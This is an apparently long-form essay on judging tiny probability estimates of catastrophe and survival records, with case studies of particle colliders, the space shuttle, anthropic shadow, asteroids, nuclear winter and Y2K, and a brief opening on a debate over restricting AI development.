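Aryeh Englander made the most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in a comment on the original essay. They had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might put the risk too low, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule about who has to justify a law, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. Englander was willing to accept their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if the risk is high.

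## Are a tiny estimate and a long record of survival good grounds for reassurance?

People who think a hazard is negligible tend to reassure others in one of two ways. Some calculate a tiny probability, as Fouchier did for his laboratory. Others point out that humanity has survived the hazard for a very long time. Either can be good evidence, but a calculation can contain a mistake, and nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

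### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is the chance of catastrophe assuming the report's argument is sound. The estimate can't allow for a mistake that nobody working on the report noticed.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so P(X) is the chance that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the chance that X happens and it isn't. Writing each part as a chain of two steps gives

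P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, but were no less likely to have made a mistake, the total would hardly change.

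The correction matters only when the estimate is very small and the stakes are very high. The same doubts would change an estimate of 10% only to 9.99%, and, as Ord and colleagues note, nobody needs to worry about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of the size of P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Researchers using a statistical model estimated that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions were for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. Around 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*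 contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

- Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
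- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance that an argument is sound is roughly the product of the chances that each of its parts is sound. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the chance of at least one flaw is about 1.2%.

But putting such error rates straight into the formula would be a mistake, because most errors are harmless. If "flawed" covers every rounding error, P(not A) is large, but the risk given a flaw is barely above the report's own figure. If it covers only errors that would overturn the conclusion, P(not A) is smaller and the risk given a flaw is larger. Either definition works, but combining P(not A) from the broad definition with the risk from the narrow one exaggerates the danger.

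The risk if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to find. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 purely as an illustration, which raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking the hazard is small but doesn't make the hazard real, so the right figure is the risk a well-informed person would estimate without that argument.

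A competing estimate by another expert is a natural candidate for the risk if the first estimate is wrong. A reader might be 99% sure that Fouchier was right about his laboratory, and otherwise accept the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, 0.01% a year. The 1% of doubt then contributes a risk of one in a million a year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure for the whole laboratory. His result could therefore reassure only a reader who was almost completely certain of it.

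One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't apply when someone has described a mechanism, however speculative.

### Particle colliders

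Physicists have occasionally had to ask whether an experiment could end the world. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls their analysis convincing but says it included no probability. Yet the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up.

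In 1999 the question arose for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that smashes gold nuclei together. Busza and colleagues considered three disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collider might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might shift empty space into a lower energy state, in a bubble that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Or it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the nuclei around it into the same matter until nothing else was left.

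The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon shouldn't still exist. The weakness of this argument is that a cosmic ray strikes something nearly stationary, so whatever it creates flies off at great speed, while two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Dar and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating how many strangelets would form in space, slow down and end up inside new stars, which would then explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, they calculated that the risk was below one in 500 million for each year that RHIC ran.

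That argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is vastly larger than the risk that the argument was supposed to put a limit on. The reasoning also had gaps. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Kent noticed that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They would live long enough to destroy the Earth if RHIC made them, but almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to produce a visible effect.

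Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%. Busza and colleagues first described the same bound as 100 million times lower than safety required, which implies that a risk of 20% a year, or 67% over five years, would be safe enough. They also thought that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

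None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. As Kent stresses, these figures were bounds, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with no risk at all. After he criticised their comments about safety margins, Busza and colleagues withdrew them and relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Those reasons may well have been enough. But the authorities had approved the experiment based partly on the original version, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked them to reconsider.

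### Several arguments instead of one

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, changed on the question of black holes. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could produce them. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, so critics asked what would happen if it didn't exist. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano published a long analysis of black holes that would not evaporate.

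A critic could reasonably find it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. But the later arguments were additions, and Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, set them out in layers:

1. Black holes this small should decay. Apart from Hawking radiation, anything that two colliding particles can create should be able to turn back into such particles.
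2. If the black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and after billions of years it is still here.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years, or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Astronomers see plenty of very old ones.

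Ellis and colleagues calculate that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

Ord and colleagues recommend this approach. If each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if a mistake that defeats the second layer always defeats the third as well, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The second and third layers both assume that cosmic rays make whatever the LHC makes. The relationship between the first and second is more helpful, because a stable black hole could lose its charge only through a process that relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If the first layer failed, the second would probably hold.

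Even so, Ord and colleagues thought that CERN's report shouldn't settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows about a one in 6.5 million chance of a disaster that kills everyone. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they considered it bold to assume this without an argument.

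It seems less bold once you list what would have to be true for a black hole to destroy the Earth. Space would need extra dimensions of the right size, and black holes would have to be stable, somehow neutral, and able to grow quickly here without destroying dense stars. There was also no rival estimate of the risk, unlike in the case of Fouchier's laboratory. But the formula does show that nobody could honestly have claimed a risk of one in a billion from a single argument, however good it looked.

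They also suggest that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show the experiment is safe while another tries to show it isn't. Kent had already proposed using two opposing teams in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he explained why ordinary scientific habits don't suit the problem. Researchers usually ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but when the question is whether an experiment will destroy the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high".

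### The space shuttle

Very few tiny estimates of disaster have been tested, but the space shuttle flew often enough to test one. The shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Price (2023) reports in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers told the investigating commission that the risk of catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000, which he describes as the level they aimed for. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, surveyed NASA's engineers and found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

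NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That loss rate, 1 in 68, is slightly worse than the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and about 1,500 times worse than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the engineers had been right.

This comparison slightly favours the engineers, because Feynman questioned them after *Challenger*, when everyone knew that at least one of the first 25 flights had ended in disaster. The 110 later flights are a fairer test, and NASA lost a shuttle on one of them. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.11% at the managers'. This result still favours the engineers' estimate by about 600 to 1, even though NASA had redesigned the part that failed on *Challenger*.

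Before the launch, an outsider could have estimated the risk without knowing whether the managers or the engineers were right. Someone who gave 90% weight to the managers' figure of 0.001% and 10% to the engineers' figure of 1% would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 (0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 1%). This was still an average over all launches. Price recalls that engineers at the company that made the boosters had recommended a delay because they feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold, and that their managers overruled them. The risk that morning was presumably much higher than 1 in 100.

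### High estimates can be wrong too

The formula gives a weighted average, so doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards whatever one would believe without it. When the argument gives one in a billion, that is almost always upwards. When it gives a very high figure, the estimate falls, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge:

| The argument's figure | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total |
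|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 73% |

A long argument for a 90% chance of doom deserves as much suspicion as a 30-step proof of safety. The expert surveys on AI are harder to adjust for the chance of faulty reasoning, because most respondents gave no argument that anyone could assess. Their estimates may already allow for some error, but nobody can tell how much.

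Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own reasoning. If they are right, a safety report's estimate of one in a billion should rise to one in a million. Even a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report deserves to be taken at face value should raise the estimate a hundredfold, to one in ten million.

### What survivors can't see

The cosmic-ray argument treats the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody could have observed the opposite. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, claim that this makes historical records misleading about the worst disasters. ("Anthropic" reasoning concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist.)

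Suppose 1,000 planets have early life, and each has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given period. One eruption in ten leaves survivors who can later study the rocks. About 500 planets escape an eruption and all of them have observers, but only about 50 of the other 500 do. So about 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. As eruptions become deadlier, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

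They think the problem affects hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on the Earth, such as asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nearby exploding stars. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, we would not be here to find its crater. Astronomers' direct searches for asteroids can help, as can the Moon's craters, which last much longer than the Earth's, though most of the large ones date from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

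### Survival is itself evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it makes the record misleading. The 9% is a prediction of what survivors will find, given a known risk. People who study real eruptions have to infer the risk from what they have found. They also know that life has survived, which is evidence that the risk is low.

The two effects cancel exactly, as an example can show. Imagine equal numbers of mild and dangerous planets. In each million years, the chance of an eruption is 10% on a mild planet and 50% on a dangerous one. On both kinds, one eruption in ten spares the inhabitants. After ten million years, 39% of the mild planets still have life, compared with 0.25% of the dangerous ones. Someone who knows only that life has survived on her planet should therefore think it about 154 times as likely to be mild as dangerous.

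Now she finds the remains of exactly one eruption. Survivors on dangerous planets find exactly one about 39% of the time, and survivors on mild planets about 10%. The discovery therefore favours "dangerous" by nearly 4 to 1, which is the part Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. But she must combine it with the 154 to 1 in favour of "mild", which leaves odds of about 40 to 1 for "mild".

If the eruptions had been harmless, one eruption in ten periods would still have been 40 times as likely on a mild planet, so the possible deaths of observers make no difference once she has counted the eruptions. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People who already have the historical record learn nothing new about the risk from the colour of the sky.

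Comparisons like this one assume that mild and dangerous planets exist side by side. A defender of the anthropic shadow could suppose instead that the laws of physics make every planet mild or every planet dangerous. In an enormous universe, some planets would have survivors either way, and all of those survivors would see a record of having been spared. If the only evidence were that somebody somewhere had survived, it would hardly favour either set of laws.

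Thomas replies by imagining a Martian called Jill, who was never at risk and studies the Earth from a distance. When she learns that life on Earth has lasted this long, she can conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling called Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth, and also knows that he is Jack. That extra knowledge seems to give him no reason to reach a different conclusion about volcanoes. Thomas admits that his full argument depends on disputed questions about how people should reason when they are unsure who or where they are. But his view has the advantage that a geologist can estimate the frequency of eruptions without first deciding how many observers the universe contains.

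### Evidence that avoids the problem

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) accepted that we could only have observed a past in which we survived, and looked for evidence free of this effect. They noted that the safety case for RHIC had ignored it, and by then the collider had been running for five years. They first looked at objects whose destruction wouldn't have harmed us. If another planet had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, astronomers would still detect its gravity but would see that it had changed. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has changed in this way, and many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years.

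This doesn't work for a collapse of empty space, which would travel at the speed of light and arrive without warning, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before anything could destroy them. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If τ is the average time between catastrophes at any given place, the chance that a region survives until time t is e^(−t/τ). They multiplied the estimated rate of planet formation at each time by this factor, then calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as ours. That chance is 5% if τ is 2.5 billion years, and only 0.1% if τ is 1.1 billion years.

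They therefore put the rate of such catastrophes below one per billion years. Natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least a thousand times as common as those in a collider, according to the Brookhaven report, so the risk from a collider would be below one in a trillion a year. That figure is far too small to take literally, by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, because the argument behind it may be flawed. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a billion, a thousand times the bound.

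Thomas thinks this indirect method was unnecessary. He treats the universe's survival for 13.7 billion years as ordinary evidence and finds that τ is at least 4.5 billion years at the same 5% level, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. So even in the case where the anthropic shadow should matter most, the philosophical dispute changes the lower bound by less than a factor of two.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

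Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's own record to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the annual rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). The method is the same as for the years without nuclear war, but the strictest version replaces the 5% chance of a clean record with one in a million, which for 200,000 years gives

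μ = 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.0069% a year

because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. This is about 1 in 14,000, or at most 0.7% a century. A longer record or a less demanding standard gives a lower limit:

| Length of record | Survival would be a one-in-a-million event | Survival would be a one-in-ten event |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (an older fossil) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
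| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the shadow could bias the result. Humans might need a long time to develop science, in which case any who study their past will find a long record of survival, even if the risk of extinction was high. In most of their models, this has little effect on the result. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few humans who survived to do science would be those who developed it unusually fast, so they would find a short history. When science depends on a single lucky step, correcting for the shadow raises the limits in the table by less than a factor of two, however slow that step is.

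The exception is a model in which science always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Our record would then say almost nothing about the risk. They find this implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. (They also put the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year at 1 in 200 million, when their formula gives 1 in 485 million. It is a good example of an error that changes nothing.)

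Other evidence supports the same conclusion and is less affected by the shadow. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The typical extinction rate for a mammal species is less than two per million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Super-eruptions may occur every 17,000 years. If each one wiped out humanity, the extinction rate would exceed most of the limits in the table, but humans survived the largest super-eruption of the last two million years, 74,000 years ago.

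The argument from humanity's long survival is good reassurance about natural risks, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of hazards or a long chain of physical reasoning. But it covers only risks that have stayed the same or declined. Humanity has lived with asteroids for its whole history, with nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and with highly capable AI for hardly any time. Nuclear weapons didn't exist in the 200,000 years before 1945, so those years are no evidence about deterrence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk in that one year would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the strictest limit.

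The limit still helps with natural hazards that people have made worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the most optimistic limit.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses the same kind of reasoning to reach a gloomy conclusion about the future. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and the eventual total might be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 in the first case and 1 in 2,000 in the second. Your position in history favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Someone who had given early extinction a 1% chance should raise it to 91%.

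The usual reply is that you were more likely to exist if there are going to be more people. If a thousand times as many people make your existence a thousand times as likely, the two effects cancel and you are back at 1%. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects this reply and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%, or 18% a century. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* defends a version of the argument in which only dangers that threaten civilisations everywhere become more likely. On that view, you should worry a little more that exploding stars are deadlier than astronomers think, but no more than before about any particular star.

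People who agree on all the facts therefore raise their estimates for every hazard, for some or for none, depending on which rule of reasoning they use, and no observation seems able to test that rule. The argument also doesn't identify what will kill us, so it can't help anyone choose a precaution. The formula for flawed arguments shows how little the argument need change an estimate. Someone who would otherwise put the annual risk at 0.02%, and who thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument for 0.2% is sound, should arrive at 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 0.02%, or 0.038%. If she gives the argument only a 1% chance, her estimate rises to about 0.022%.

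## Which earlier warnings were called self-serving, and how did they turn out?

Critics called disaster warnings self-serving long before anyone made that charge about warnings on AI. Some of the earlier disputes are old enough that we can now tell whether the hazard was real.

### Asteroids and the weapons laboratories

In the early 1990s Congress asked NASA how to find asteroids that might hit the Earth and what could be done about them. NASA sponsored two workshops, and Time's *Look Out*, published early in 1993, describes what they proposed. Astronomers at the first wanted $50 million for six telescopes, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run them. The telescopes would search mainly for asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could do damage worldwide. The second workshop met at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and many of the guests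 were weapons scientists. They calculated that only a nuclear explosion could deflect a large asteroid spotted late.

The Cold War had just ended, and these scientists were short of work. Some people at the workshop told the press that supporters of "Star Wars", the American missile-defence programme, were using asteroids as an excuse to revive their jobs. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who wrote a book about the Livermore weapons laboratory, made the same charge to the Center for Public Integrity in 2013. He called the interest in asteroids "a response to the loss of the weapons lab mission", and pointed out that it began when the Cold War ended and faded in the United States once the laboratories had new work maintaining old warheads.

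That is reasonable evidence of a motive, but the timing has another explanation. Scientists had spent the previous decade collecting evidence that impacts caused mass extinctions, so the subject would probably have attracted attention in 1992 even if weapons designers had had plenty of other work. The rewards were also small. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the United States spent less than $5 million a year on asteroid defence for a long time. David Dearborn, the leading advocate of the nuclear option, worked on it in his own time for about a decade before he got a modest grant.

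Mellor's *Colliding Worlds* (2007) took the criticism further by linking asteroid research to the legitimisation of war in space. That objection could be right even if asteroids were as dangerous as anyone claimed.

The weapons scientists did exaggerate, at least at first. Morrison (2003), the NASA astronomer who had chaired the first workshop, describes a paper that Lowell Wood of Livermore and his colleagues presented at Los Alamos. Wood claimed that any asteroid more than 4 metres across would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact. He thought this happened about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average. At that rate, asteroids would have killed tens of thousands of people over the twentieth century, and people would have noticed that many deaths. Wood's asteroids were also about the size of an intercontinental missile, which his colleagues already knew how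 to plan to shoot down, and the astronomers wondered whether this was a coincidence.

A natural test came in October 2008, when astronomers spotted an object 2 to 5 metres across heading for Earth. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), it broke up over the Sudanese desert the next day, and searchers found 3.9 kilograms of fragments. Wood's idea wasn't physically absurd, because a meteorite only 1 to 2 metres across had surprised specialists by digging a crater in Peru the year before. But one unusual crater is far from enough evidence for hundreds of deaths a year.

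Morrison had an interest too, because his group wanted the telescopes, but his opponents came to agree with him about the hazard. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, had supported Wood at Los Alamos in January 1992. By that spring Teller accepted that small asteroids weren't a problem, and by 1995 he was using the astronomers' figures for large ones. But he still favored a nuclear defense. At Los Alamos he had suggested developing a bomb a million times as powerful as any yet built, and he kept asking for nuclear tests on passing asteroids after nearly everyone else at a 1993 conference in Sicily had preferred to wait.

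### What the telescopes found

The searches went ahead and measured the hazard better than any argument about motives could. In early 1993 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids over a kilometre across with orbits that crossed the Earth's, and thought another 2,000 remained undiscovered. Estimates of the total then fell. Chapman (2004) gave 1,100 and the National Research Council 940, while Tricarico (2016), in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, estimated 920, give or take 10. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 still undiscovered, for a total of about 924.

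The remaining danger comes almost entirely from the ones nobody has found. The National Research Council's committee said in 2010 that none of the large asteroids then known would threaten the Earth within a century. It also cites an average chance of collision of 1.6 in a billion a year for each near-Earth object. Multiplying that by the number not yet found, and by 100 years, gives a rough figure for the danger at each date:

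| | Estimated total over 1 km | Not yet found | Chance that one of these hits within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 2010 | 940 | 140 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 2025 | 924 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

The figure fell fortyfold. If the astronomers of 1993 had known the true total, they would have expected to find about 820 more asteroids instead of 2,000, so their overestimate accounts for a factor of about 2.4. The other factor of 16 comes from finding asteroids and calculating that they would miss Earth. The last row is probably a little too low, because the asteroids that have escaped every search may have unusual orbits. It also leaves out comets that take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. These comets made up at most about 1% of the original danger, but the searches have hardly reduced the danger from them, so they make up a larger share of what is left.

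This history could be described as a false alarm or as a success. The astronomers overestimated the number of large asteroids by more than a factor of two, and they stood to gain from a high number. But they had asked for money to count the asteroids, and that count showed their estimate was too high. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics (2015)*, a review of the searches, says that the searches have mostly removed the risk of an unforeseen impact with devastating effects worldwide.

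Once astronomers had nearly finished searching for the large asteroids, they began looking for those over 140 metres, which could devastate a region. According to the review, these smaller objects account for about 90% of the remaining danger from undiscovered asteroids, which is a reason to search for them even if a suspicious reader might see another group of scientists looking for work. NASA's 2025 count implies that 45% of the asteroids over 140 metres have been found, and a NASA official quoted by The Washington Times (2026) put the share at about 40%.

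Researchers also estimate how many people asteroids kill in an average year. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports that NASA in 2003 expected the figure to be about 150 by 2008, and that the National Research Council's 2010 update put it at 91. The figure fell partly because estimates of tsunami deaths and of the number of medium-sized asteroids were lowered, which outweighed a new finding that explosions in the air may do more damage than earlier studies had assumed. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* compares the 91 with the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change. The comparison is arithmetically fair, but asteroids kill no one in almost every year, and the average comes mostly from rare impacts that would each kill an enormous number of people. The council's deliberately pessimistic model assumed that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across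 would kill a tenth of humanity.

Specialists still disagree about how to stop an asteroid. Jay Melosh, a planetary scientist, preferred to ram asteroids with a heavy spacecraft, and had helped to run a NASA mission that did this to a comet. Dearborn replied that he understood the nuclear option better because he had seen classified data, an argument that is hard for outsiders to assess. The National Research Council's committee, of which both men were members, called nuclear explosives a last resort, but also the only option against an object more than about 500 metres across found less than a decade before impact. In 2022 NASA pushed a small asteroid off course by hitting it with a spacecraft. That supports Melosh on small objects with long warning, but doesn't affect the committee's point about large ones.

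One asteroid warning was false. Around the end of 2009, Anatoly Perminov, the head of the Russian space agency, said an unnamed scientist had told him that an asteroid would "surely" hit the Earth in the 2030s. The Space Review mentions speculation that he wanted attention and funding. People could judge the warning without knowing his motive, because astronomers had already tracked the asteroid, Apophis, well enough to call an impact in 2036 quite unlikely.

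### Nuclear winter

A decade before the Los Alamos meeting, Teller had been the accuser. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. If the soot rose above the weather, rain couldn't wash it out, and sunlight would warm it and keep it there for years. The ground below would go dark and temperatures would fall below freezing even in summer, which Sagan and his colleagues called nuclear winter.

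*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. Sagan argued that a country that launched a successful first strike might still destroy itself by disrupting the climate, which made such a strike irrational and weakened the case for building the weapons to carry one out. Teller called him a "propagandizer", and other scientists at Livermore accused the theory's supporters of using science for partisan ends. These critics had their own interest in the dispute, because the Reagan administration was expanding the American arsenal and their laboratory benefited from the spending.

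The accusation was partly true, because Sagan wanted disarmament and said so. Teller argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether the cooling would happen, but he didn't claim it was impossible. On asteroids, he later treated ignorance as a reason to start testing bombs. In both cases he seems to have treated uncertainty as a reason for more nuclear weapons research, although he would have argued the same way if he sincerely believed in nuclear technology. The two never made up. Morrison recalls that when the editor of a book on asteroids asked them to write a chapter together in the 1990s, Teller was willing to have a co-author as long as it wasn't Sagan.

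Larger studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling. From 2007, university and civilian government scientists using better climate models found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the planet enough to do serious harm. They also found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's much smaller arsenals, could cool the planet as much as the last ice age did, or more. In 2018 a team from Los Alamos published a study of a regional war that found much less reason for alarm.

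The scientists still divide roughly by employer. They mostly agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they disagree about whether that much would get there.

Congress ordered a review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and didn't say which side was right. It found that many older studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist, and it proposed a large war of 2,000 warheads as a more realistic case for future work. Some of the greatest uncertainties were how much there is to burn in a modern city, how fires would spread through rubble, and how much of the smoke would be black soot.

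These uncertainties multiply, because the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is roughly

fuel × share that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that rises high enough

Suppose each of the four could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four errors went the same way, the total would be wrong by a factor of 16. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and a factor of four would be more typical. Even that range could cover both a bad growing season and a worldwide famine, so honest scientists using the same climate model could reach very different conclusions.

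Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their scientists' judgement. He quotes a Los Alamos climate scientist who told the committee that researchers should be "very even handed" because the subject affects national security. Ross rightly objects that preferring a moderate estimate to a severe one, whatever the observations show, is itself a bias. He also claims that a first-strike posture seems to be a lasting aim of the laboratories' scientists, but his evidence is little more than one man's rambling answer and the laboratories' failure to collaborate with outsiders.

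Dismissing people for their interests would rule out everyone in this debate. Sagan wanted disarmament, and the laboratories wanted weapons research. An arms-control organisation published Ross's article. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the review by the National Academies. Knowing these interests doesn't help determine how high soot rises from a burning city, but experiments and better fire models might.

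There has been no nuclear war, so the prediction of nuclear winter remains untested. Fear of nuclear winter may have made such a war less likely. Ross says that Mikhail Gorbachev took the possibility far more seriously than the Reagan administration did, and the Soviet Union and the United States later signed treaties that cut their arsenals. If the warning contributed to those cuts, it was useful whether or not the soot would have risen as Sagan expected.

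### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900, and any calculation that depended on dates might go wrong. Some commentators predicted that power, banking and air traffic control would fail. Consultants charged for finding and repairing the faults, and software companies sold replacements. The usual estimates put worldwide spending at hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few serious failures occurred that night, and many people concluded that the industry had frightened its customers into paying for nothing.

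The fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the change of date, and some of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Programmers had also found many such faults in advance by setting the clocks on test machines forward and seeing what broke. These tests are better evidence than the quiet night, because they were run on programs that had not yet been repaired.

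The quiet night is weak evidence about whether the repairs were needed. Suppose that serious faults were widespread and that the repairs had an 80% chance of preventing visible disruption. If the danger had been exaggerated, the chance of a quiet night would have been about 99%. A quiet night therefore favours exaggeration by 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, so both people who had expected trouble and people who had expected none could feel vindicated on New Year's Day.

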